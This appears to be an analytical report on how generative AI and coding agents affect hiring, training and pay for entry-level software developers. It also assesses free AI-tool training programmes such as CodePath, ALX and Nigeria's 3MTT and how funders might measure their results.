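All the payroll comparisons are based on what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not an employer uses it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) used résumés and job advertisements to compare US firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. According to the Stanford lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was steepest in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers also increasingly dropped the tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

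Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't comes closer to showing an effect of AI, but firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that already planned to manage with fewer juniors may buy AI for that reason, in which case the plan explains both the purchase and the hiring. Other firms may stop recruiting because they expect to buy AI tools later, which would make the difference between them and the adopters look smaller. The Danish surveys found no such link at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, although encouragement may involve much less than what Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger count as adoption.

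If the finding holds, it matters for access to AI tools as well as for jobs. Firms that adopt AI are the most likely to give beginners paid tools, and they would also be the ones employing fewer beginners.

The payroll researchers couldn't make the same comparison because ADP conceals employers' names, so they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and the drop was smallest in the states with the lowest use. But Claude use is also higher in states with many computing workers, where the end of the technology boom would have hurt most.

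Even a list of employers and their AI licences would give no information about the applicants. The payroll data would include Ana as one employed developer whether or not she had a coding agent. Ben would be missing from the data whether an employer had rejected him for lack of practice with agents or had never opened the position.

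## What employers now ask of beginners

Payroll records show that firms hired fewer young developers, but not what those firms wanted from the applicants they rejected. Job advertisements give a better indication, because employers list the experience and skills they expect. But advertisements show only the employer's side of hiring, and a company may end up hiring someone with less experience than it asked for, or nobody.

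### A smaller share of posts for beginners

In December 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that teaches girls to program, released *Computer Science Still Matters*. According to Girls Who Code, the researchers analysed tens of millions of job postings, traced the careers of women who had studied computer science, and held focus groups with women in technical work. They counted a job as entry-level if it asked for at most two years of experience. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the main figures for US software developers.

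| | Early 2022 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postings asking for two years or less | 19.3% | 14.1% | −27% |
| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% | +49% |
| Median advertised pay, entry-level | about $95,000 | $114,000 | +20% |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 | +26% |

The 27 percent fall was in beginners' share of job postings, although headlines reported it as a fall in the number of postings for beginners. If total postings had doubled, the same fall in share would have left 46 percent more postings for beginners. The number of beginner postings also fell, by nearly 30 percent since ChatGPT's launch.

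Pay for beginners rose almost as fast as pay for seniors, though it has slipped since late 2025. The model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) predicts this combination of fewer posts and higher pay if AI has taken over the easy parts of a job. In the model, automating simple tasks leaves work that demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Automating hard tasks lets more people do the job, and pay falls.

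Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, who worked on the study, told Lichtenberg that pandemic overhiring explains part of the decline but not its size, and that paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists show the same pattern. A general slowdown in office hiring would also affect all of those jobs, so the shared pattern is weaker evidence for AI than it sounds. Rao also called the decline statistically significant, but with tens of millions of postings, almost any change would be, whatever caused it.

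### The same job titles with more experience required

The most careful study of postings, *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026), covers an earlier period. It uses 5.7 million US advertisements for software developers from 2019 to March 2025, and its main analysis compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. It counts posts as junior if they require three years' experience or less, and leaves out advertisements that state no experience requirement.

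Junior postings fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones, and the average experience requirement rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years within twelve months. The average could have risen because firms advertised for more lead engineers and fewer ordinary ones, or because they asked for more experience from the ordinary ones. When the researchers recalculated it with the mix of job titles held at its earlier level, almost the entire increase remained. Employers were asking for more years of experience for a title such as "software engineer" in late 2023 than they had for the same title in 2022.

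Westby and colleagues found no such change among mechanical engineers, whose work AI affects less, but mechanical engineering also didn't have software's boom and bust. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that employers tend to raise their requirements when many people are looking for work, and in 2023 a firm could often find an experienced developer whom another company had just laid off. Other computing occupations are a better comparison. Junior posts there also fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ones, so part of the change extended well beyond software development. Posts for junior developers fell by a further 11 to 13 percent, which is the part of the decline that AI coding tools explain best.

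The fall was larger at the biggest firms, about 20 percent against 13 percent elsewhere, although the difference could be chance.

The skills that junior job advertisements asked for are harder to interpret. Westby and colleagues compared each skill with its earlier trend and found that problem solving and attention to detail had become more associated with junior posts, by two to four percentage points. Interpersonal communication rose by far the most, but only because its trend line had dropped to an unrealistic zero. Knowledge of machine learning fell far below its trend. Junior posts requiring it dropped from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, which the paper calls a fall of 86.1 percent, though its counts give 46 percent. Senior posts requiring it fell by about 9 percent. Learning to build AI models therefore didn't protect beginners. The study ends too early to show whether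 being good with coding agents does.

### Recovering totals and smaller employers

Demand for developers as a whole has picked up. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software postings had grown by almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while postings of all kinds fell by 7 percent. This growth doesn't fit the prediction that agents will replace developers outright. The recovery started from a low point, though. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* put postings at 72 on 1 May 2026, on an index where February 2020 is 100.

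Little of the recent growth in job postings has been for beginners. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. If 100 postings grew to 114, about ten of the extra 14 were for senior roles, and the other four were for all other levels, including mid-level.

Graduates who find jobs aren't badly paid. Fore (2026), in *Despite the constant ‘job apocalypse’ warnings*, reported a survey of employers that projected a starting salary of about $81,000 for computer science graduates in 2026, up nearly 7 percent. But that figure covers only the graduates firms hire, and the number hired is in doubt. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, reported an Associated Press analysis that put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 percent. They attribute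 part of that to the huge numbers of students who enrolled during the coding boom.

Universities say that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. Jack Zemke, a Tulane graduate, had sent out hundreds of applications and received almost no response. After Zemke talked about a group project, an AI-powered search tool, at an engineering conference, a civil engineering firm offered Zemke a job as its in-house AI "evangelist". A year later Zemke moved to an AI start-up.

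Most beginners seem unlikely to find work at start-ups. According to Northeastern University's summary of figures from the investment firm SignalFire, early-stage start-ups hired 7 percent more engineers in 2025 than in 2019 but about 76 percent fewer people at entry level. At twelve large technology companies, entry-level hiring fell by about 65 percent. The small employers that hire graduates are therefore probably ordinary businesses like Zemke's first employer, where a beginner may be the only person who knows much about software.

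Some large employers say they are protecting their junior recruitment. Bank of America has held its intake at about 4,000 people, according to McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI*, though probably only some of these recruits write software. Heavy spending on data centres also gives large technology companies a reason to cut back on staff that has little to do with what AI can do. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) in April said it was hard to separate this pressure on staff budgets from the effect of AI doing entry-level work.

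### AI experience as a requirement

Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 47 percent of US software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April. The share was 46.7 percent in Britain in June, according to The Decoder, and 48 percent in Ireland, according to Irish Tech News' *Indeed 2026 Trends Report*.

A job posting that mentions AI does not always require applicants to know how to use it. Indeed Hiring Lab examined US postings in all occupations from July 2024 to June 2025. Of those that mentioned AI, 52 percent referred to building AI tools or using AI models directly, while about a quarter gave little idea of how the job would involve AI. Some employers appear to mention AI to look modern.

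Other advertisements name products. Thunderbit's *AI Fluency Hiring Demand Jumps 24% to 36%* counted mentions of tools in the May 2026 hiring thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Claude and Claude Code together came up 29 times, the code editor Cursor eight times and Copilot six. Thunderbit sells AI software and this is one thread, so the counts are weak evidence about employers in general. Still, GitHub's free student plan doesn't include the tool that came up most.

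This is how a paid tool can become a cost of entry. Suppose Ben builds a project with an agent to show employers, and it takes 40 of the fifty-round sessions priced earlier. Those sessions would cost $30 on a mid-range model and $100 on Anthropic's strongest public model. It would take 15 months of Ben's reported student allowance to cover the $30. If Ben kept up a professional's level of use through a six-month job search, at $150 to $250 a month, the bill would be $900 to $1,500. Ana practises during paid work, on the employer's account.

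The cost of meeting a requirement for AI experience depends on what kind of experience the employer wants. Forty sessions on a light model cost $2, so anyone with a computer and a bank card can truthfully claim some experience with agents. Claiming it helps, since invented candidates with AI skills did better in the CV experiment described earlier. Experience running long tasks on strong models is expensive to get, and Zemke described AI jobs that expect new hires "to be able to jump in" at the frontier.

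Employers who require AI experience may be asking for the wrong thing. In Anthropic's comparison, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded only 3 or 4 percentage points more often than newer users, and some of that difference didn't come from learning. If experience adds so little, a firm could teach a new hire the tool within weeks, and the requirement mostly sorts applicants by who already had access. Even if an employer treats AI experience as a sign of curiosity, the requirement also favors applicants who could afford to try the tools.

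Interviews are harder to study because companies rarely publish what happens in them. Employers have a reason to watch candidates work, since students with very different knowledge produced equally good programs once they had an agent. In *The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Chelsea Troy, an engineer at Mozilla who teaches at the University of Chicago, about how companies now evaluate developers. Troy argued that agents could help engineers experiment more and test alternatives. If interviewers come to look for that habit, candidates who can afford more credits will have an advantage even if the company lends everyone the same agent for the interview, because practising at home with three designs instead of one uses three times the credits.

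### How beginners pay for their training

A firm that trains a junior developer risks losing them to a rival once they are trained, because most of what they learn is useful to other employers. The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms won't pay for such general training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms usually get around this by giving beginners routine work that pays for their training while they learn. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, and a software firm gets its small bugs fixed and its tests written.

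In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo says of AI, "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo calculate when apprenticeship remains viable. They define an expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may become unprofitable.

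A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. A beginner has no money to buy training and can leave at any time, so the firm passes on its know-how gradually and keeps the value of the beginner's work, minus a basic wage, until the training ends. Let *x* be what a fully trained developer produces in a year beyond that wage, *s* what the beginner produces at the start, and *r* the rate at which both sides discount future money. The beginner will stay only if skill keeps growing at the rate *r*. Getting from *s* to *x* therefore takes

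*T* = ln(*x* / *s*) / *r* years.

The beginner's output grows at the firm's discount rate, so each year of training is worth *s* in today's money, and the firm's total return is *s* × *T*. A beginner who starts with very little skill brings in little each year, while one who starts with a lot soon finishes training and leaves. The return is highest when *s* = *x* / *e*, or 37 percent of full output.

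AI is an obstacle for beginners only when it can already do work at their level. The firm then has to bring them up to AI's level before their work is worth anything. The figures in the table are invented, with *r* set at 20 percent.

| Situation | Fully trained output per year | AI alone | Beginner starts at | Years of training | Firm's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | – | $74,000 | 5.0 | $368,000 |
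| AI matches a half-trained developer | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| AI comes close to a trained developer | $200,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | 1.1 | $179,000 |
| The same AI also doubles a trained developer's output | $400,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | 4.6 | $733,000 |

If recruiting and mentoring a beginner costs the firm $250,000 of senior people's time, hiring pays in every row except the third. The second row shows that AI can do half of a trained developer's work and barely reduce the firm's gain from hiring. In the fourth, the ratio is 2.5, which is below *e*, yet the firm earns twice what it did before AI. A ratio above *e* guarantees that training pays, but training can also pay at a lower ratio if AI raises experts' output enough.

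Nobody has measured this ratio for software. A company could estimate it, as Kellogg Insight suggests, by comparing what its best-trained people produce using AI to what AI produces alone. The ratio would probably vary by type of software, and it would change with each new model.

### Who the beginner learns from

Ide's model, introduced earlier, also accounts for the quality of the mentor, whose skill the novice inherits. Suppose a project has enough routine work for five novices. If machines do one fifth of it, each expert hires four novices, and the best quarter of experts can employ every novice. If machines do three fifths, each expert hires only two, so it takes the best half of experts to employ them all. Every novice still has a job, but the average mentor falls from about the 88th percentile of experts to the 75th. Ten years later those novices become mentors and pass on the lower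 skill they inherited.

The loss disappears if AI also saves supervision time. An expert who can run two such projects at once hires four novices again, and one who can run three trains more people than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the case where the loss remains, perhaps because the time savings are still small or because people can only pay attention to so much. Ide also mentions anecdotal reports of computer science graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. These reports seem like good news for employment, but the model also predicts this pattern when mentoring declines.

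Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on engineers at a large US company, which supports the idea that the mentor matters. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to hire these younger engineers away, as Becker would have predicted.

### If AI makes beginners productive sooner

AI also helps beginners. Support workers with two months' experience who used an AI assistant performed as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who didn't. A junior developer who becomes useful six months sooner should be more attractive to hire.

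That conclusion depends partly on how much software people want. If ten juniors complete 100 tasks a month, and AI lets each of them complete 15 instead of ten, seven juniors can do the same work. The firm will keep all ten only if it finds 50 percent more work worth doing. Westby and colleagues also point out that a tool can raise juniors' output while lowering the number a firm needs. The recovery in postings suggests that demand is growing, but so far the growth has gone mostly to seniors.

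It also depends on whether the beginner adds anything to the AI. The support assistant only made suggestions, so the firm still needed a worker to produce the output. A senior developer can give a coding agent the small tasks a junior would have done, so the useful comparison is between a junior with an agent and the agent alone. Kellogg Insight describes another problem in law firms, where juniors who start on advanced work finish their training sooner, leaving the firm less time to earn back its costs.

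Finally, juniors have to learn while producing code faster. Those who hand in code they don't understand look productive early but never become the expensive experts in the table's last row. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that the only entry-level work that still forms experts is work AI can't do, which is the hardest work in the firm. Beginners used to reach it last. A firm that wants to develop its own seniors would have to give juniors some of this work early, without help, and accept worse results for a while. Few managers are likely to do this while a competitor can hire away the people they train.

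### Senior developers in ten years

Suppose 1,000 beginners used to start each year, and 400 of them were senior developers ten years later. If 30 percent fewer start and nothing else changes, 280 will become senior developers. Firms could promote a larger share, or train more people once seniors become scarce and expensive, but a firm that notices the shortage in 2033 needs years to fix it. Firms also still face Becker's poaching problem, so each has a reason to wait for others to do the training.

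Students are already reacting, and enrolment in computing at four-year universities fell by 8.1 percent in 2025–26, more than in any other field, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. That leaves fewer graduates competing for each entry-level post and fewer who will become senior developers. If AI learns to do senior work too, this may never cause a shortage, and students who skipped the degree will have made the right choice.

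The losses won't fall evenly. Women hold 27 percent of technology jobs, according to Girls Who Code, and CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* reports a LinkedIn study that found them under-represented in the better-paid AI roles driving the recovery. When employers recruit people with ten years' experience instead of graduates, they choose from those who entered the profession a decade ago, so any progress in who enters takes longer to show.

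India has more at stake than most countries because its IT services firms have hired very large numbers of graduates each year for routine work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that beginners could start by supervising and correcting AI, and sketches such a career path for call centres, but leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign the jobs. Low wages give Indian firms less reason to automate junior work, as the earlier comparison of plan prices and pay suggested, but their foreign clients may still decide they no longer need to buy that work.

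People without savings or contacts are also at a disadvantage. Rayo discusses having trainees repay the firm by working for lower pay after their training, which suits those who can live on less for a few years. Zemke found a job through a conversation at a conference after hundreds of applications had failed. Career changers are also screened for experience, but they have no university to send them to conferences. A nurse who retrained at 35 has zero years of software experience, just like a 22-year-old graduate.

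## Programmes that give learners tools and teaching

Beginners without an employer have to find their own tools, mentors and contacts. Several programmes offer some of these for free. Most publish how many people they reached and some publish how many found work, but few compare their learners with similar people who didn't take part. The evidence is therefore strongest on access, weaker on jobs and weakest on learning.

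### CodePath and Anthropic

CodePath is a US nonprofit that teaches computing to college students alongside their degrees. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that CodePath would build its courses around Claude and Claude Code. The partnership covers more than 20,000 students at community colleges, state universities and historically Black colleges. Over 40 percent of CodePath's students come from families earning under $50,000 a year. People who are no longer students would probably not qualify.

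The new pathway has three courses, and students contribute to real open-source projects in the last one. According to CodePath's *Build AI Software with Claude Code*, each course has an instructor, lasts ten weeks and takes four to six hours a week. Tuition and Claude Code are free. The course page lists 4,000 students, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's announcement. It doesn't give a usage limit or an end date for the free access.

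CodePath's 2025 annual report, *Engineering the Future of AI Native Tech*, reports that 62 percent of graduates had full-time technical jobs. The share was 67 percent for students who had completed one course, 71 percent for two and 76 percent for three. The 62 percent must cover a different set of students, because an average can't be lower than every group in it. CodePath calls these findings "correlational, not causal". Students who finish three courses probably have more drive and free time than those who stop after one, and they might have found jobs anyway. Almost all the students counted took their courses before the partnership, so the figures don't show what Claude added.

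CodePath's best evidence of students' skill comes from its first open-source course, which 295 students took in 2025. They submitted just over 110 merge requests (pull requests), and the projects' reviewers accepted 65, so at most 22 percent of the students got code into a real project. Still, the reviewers had no reason to favour CodePath, and 63 percent of the students surveyed had never completed an open-source contribution before.

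CodePath spent $1,630 per enrolment in 2025, and donations made up about 80 percent of its income. It wants colleges to adopt its courses as part of their degrees so that its work can continue after its grants end. Howard University now offers one for credit, and Delaware State University has made CodePath's interview course a graduation requirement. College adoption secures the teaching, but the AI tools still need funding.

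CodePath also runs two routes into paid work. Salesforce, a software company, trains CodePath students at its offices for ten weeks, and everyone in the 2025 group went on to an internship there. Only 130 students have taken part since 2022. The other route, Claude Corps, pays 1,000 people early in their careers to spend a year helping nonprofits use AI. In *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), Anthropic commits $150 million, or $150,000 per fellow, about the cost of 92 CodePath enrolments. Much of the fellows' work may not be software development. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that Anthropic will evaluate the scheme after its first year.

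### Rwanda and Nigeria

ALX, a company that trains young Africans for technology jobs, began a partnership with Anthropic and the Rwandan government in late 2025. ALX's learners across Africa got Chidi, a tutor built on Claude that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In Rwanda, up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants could also take a course on AI tools, and graduates of the pilot get a year of access to Claude. Anthropic covers the cost of running the model, ALX provides the training, and the government makes no financial commitment, according to *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of Education.

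Unless the partners extend the free year, graduates will have to pay or stop using the tools when it ends. A $20 monthly plan would take about 4 percent of a junior developer's assumed pay in Kenya, and probably a larger share in Rwanda, which is poorer.

At the launch, the partners published only usage figures. ALX said it had deployed Chidi to more than 200,000 learners, and the ministry counted 1,100 conversations in two days. Even if each conversation came from a different learner, those learners would be about half a percent of the 200,000. Two days is too short to judge a tutor, and Rwanda's education minister promised to assess the pilot on "measurable improvements". Whitehead (2026) has since announced the partners' report on their first year, in *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*, on 30 November.

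Nigeria's government runs a much larger scheme called 3 Million Technical Talent, or 3MTT, which teaches digital skills in general. It aims to train three million people by 2027, according to Techsoma. In January, Launch Base Africa (2026) reported that the pilot phase had trained more than 135,000 people and led to 15,000 "job and career pathways", equal to about 11 percent of the number trained. Another 1.8 million people were in the pipeline. Launch Base Africa argues that Nigeria has plenty of talented people but too little capital to hire them.

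ITWeb Africa reported that the total of 15,000 includes entrepreneurship, so the number of people who found jobs is probably lower. Some placements may also be temporary. In 2024 the European Union and the United Nations Development Programme placed 3,000 fellows in 3MTT for twelve months, according to UNDP's *Nigeria Jubilee Fellows Programme (NJFP) Places 3000 Fellows* (2024). Techsoma also describes a scheme with the same partners that places graduates at no cost to employers, so a fair count would have to check who still has a job after the subsidy ends.

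The government has also asked participants to post before-and-after stories on social media, with laptops and tablets as prizes, according to Condia. People who found no work after the training are unlikely to enter.

The gap between 3MTT's 11 percent and CodePath's 62 percent is a poor measure of teaching quality, because CodePath's learners are degree students in a much richer job market and the two programmes count different things as success.

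### Training for developers who already have work

Andela, a company that connects engineers around the world with employers, trains engineers to use GitHub Copilot. The eight-week course includes mentoring and is free for engineers, according to TechIntelPro. Andela reported that 92 percent of the first 200 engineers completed it and that 86 people had earned a GitHub certificate. By 2026, about 3,000 engineers had taken part.

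GitHub's *Scaling AI opportunity across the globe* describes engineers learning on the systems they already maintain. One of them, a Brazilian with more than 25 years' experience, estimated a productivity gain of around 50 percent, but this is one person's guess and GitHub sells the tool.

Andela chose developers whose jobs already involved complex systems, and GitHub's account is mostly about people in mid-career. The programme may therefore narrow the gap between developers in Lagos and London while widening the gap between beginners and experienced developers in Lagos.

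### Tools alone or tools with teaching

GitHub argues that adoption can stall when a company just hands out licences and tells teams to experiment. GitHub has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells Copilot training as well as Copilot, but the Danish surveys also found more chatbot use where employers combined a chatbot with training and encouragement.

A free licence also helps people more if they already know a lot. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Giving everyone the same agent could therefore widen the gap unless beginners also get teaching.

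The clearest randomised test of AI combined with teaching involved pupils at public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, they used an AI tutor after school, with structured lessons and a teacher's support. World Bank researchers estimated the gain at one and a half to two years of typical learning in similar settings, according to Ya Libnan's *Six weeks, remarkable progress* (2026). If pupils in those settings usually learn little in a year, a gain of two years may be a modest rise in test scores. The comparison group had only its usual schooling, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the AI.

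Other trials tested the tool without a teacher. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people who studied on their own with AI did better in an exam than those limited to traditional resources. Fewer of them dropped out, so the comparison understates the benefit if the weakest people without AI left and overstates it if the strongest did. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Teaching could help by getting students to use AI as a tutor, although the programming students whom Xiao and colleagues taught to write better prompts did no better in their exams.

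Reviews of school research reach similar conclusions. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers. Tools designed to teach looked more promising than general ones. By November, the number of papers with strong causal evidence had risen to 52, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) from Stanford's AI Hub for Education.

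A trial needs four groups to separate the effect of the tool from that of the teaching: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. CodePath and Anthropic plan a simpler study. CodePath's *Building in Public* sets out two questions: whether students who learn with AI build lasting skills, compared with students on courses without it, and whether their use of AI predicts how well they do when they no longer have it. CodePath planned a first briefing for late spring. Students choose their courses, so the comparison will have to account for differences between students before they enrolled.

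### Whether free access is just marketing

AI companies have a commercial reason to teach students with their own products. A developer who has learned on Claude Code may ask for it at work, where it costs the employer $150 to $250 a month. Students also form loyalties. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects* (2026), two students said they preferred Claude because of how Anthropic's leaders had behaved. A company can also withdraw what it gives, as GitHub did when it cut back its student plan.

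An article in The Register, summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic pushes Claude into CodePath AI curriculum*, also questioned whether access to Claude would let poorer students "shape the AI economy", as CodePath's chief executive had put it. Anthropic also spends heavily on people who already have good jobs. In October it promised $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, starting with staff of firms such as Accenture and Morgan Stanley (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026). That is $10,000 per engineer, about six times what CodePath spends per enrolment.

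The reply is that wealthy colleges provide these tools anyway. Harvard began giving its undergraduates Claude this summer. If CodePath turned Anthropic down, its students would have less access than Harvard's, and Anthropic would still be recruiting future customers at Harvard.

The gift matters more if it would be expensive to replace. If CodePath students used tokens at the same hourly rate as Anthropic's business customers, but for five hours a week instead of forty, ten weeks of Claude Code would cost $43 to $72 per student at list prices. That is 3 to 4 percent of what CodePath spends per enrolment, most of which goes to teaching and support. A funder worried about dependence on one company could buy the tools itself, or have students learn on two companies' agents.

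The criticism that these programmes are marketing is therefore strongest where learners get a licence but little teaching. A ten-week course that teaches people to review code is useful whichever coding agent their employer buys.

### What a funder should measure

The success rate among people who finish a programme is the easiest figure to publish and one of the least informative. Suppose 400 beginners apply for 200 places and the programme chooses by lottery. Of those admitted, 140 finish, which is 70 percent, the standard in a CodePath job advertisement on Jobs Radar. A year later, 87 of the 140 have developer jobs, so the programme can advertise a 62 percent success rate.

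But 15 of the 60 who dropped out also found jobs, so 102 of the 200 who won the draw, or 51 percent, found jobs. Among the 200 who lost the draw, 90 found jobs, or 45 percent. The programme raised the chance of a job by 6 percentage points, which is 12 extra jobs. At $1,630 a place, each extra job cost about $27,000.

Even that result could be luck, because the standard error is about 5 points with 200 people in each group. The programme would need roughly 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point effect. CodePath is big enough for that, but most programmes would have to pool their results.

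Jobs alone don't show whether beginners are catching up with experienced developers. CodePath compares its graduates' pay with that of the average computer science student, who is also a beginner. A funder should give both beginners and experienced developers the same test, for example finding 20 bugs in AI-written code without AI. These scores are invented:

| Bugs found out of 20 | At the start | A year later, without the programme | A year later, with the programme |
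|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Experienced developers | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Gap | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Beginners on the programme improved by 5 bugs, but they would have improved by 3 without it, so the programme added 2. If only beginners take part, the gap after a year is 16 − 11 = 5, compared with 7 without the programme. If experienced developers join too, they gain 3 from it, and the gap is 19 − 11 = 8. That is wider than if the programme had never run, even though both groups have learned more.

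*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) shows how to run such a test. The researchers gave a random group an AI assistant for a work task, then had everyone answer questions without it and compared people with more and less education. When they offered the assistant to those who hadn't had it, 61 percent of the less educated and 63 percent of the more educated were interested. So a gap in results doesn't necessarily mean that one group is less interested in AI.

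A second round of the test should allow AI, because employers want people who can direct an agent as well as check its work. Funders can also count the kinds of experience employers look at. In CodePath's survey of engineering leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 38 percent named side projects or portfolios among the signals that matter most outside the interview, and 35 percent named internships.

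Programmes should count separately how many people finish the course and how many get a place at a company, as Jabbari and Chung (2026) do in their study of LaunchCode, a US programme that combines a coding course with an apprenticeship. If most people finish but few get a place, more teaching won't help much, and the money would be better spent paying firms to take apprentices. The last count should come a year after the free tools end, when the funder can see who still uses an agent and who is paying for it.
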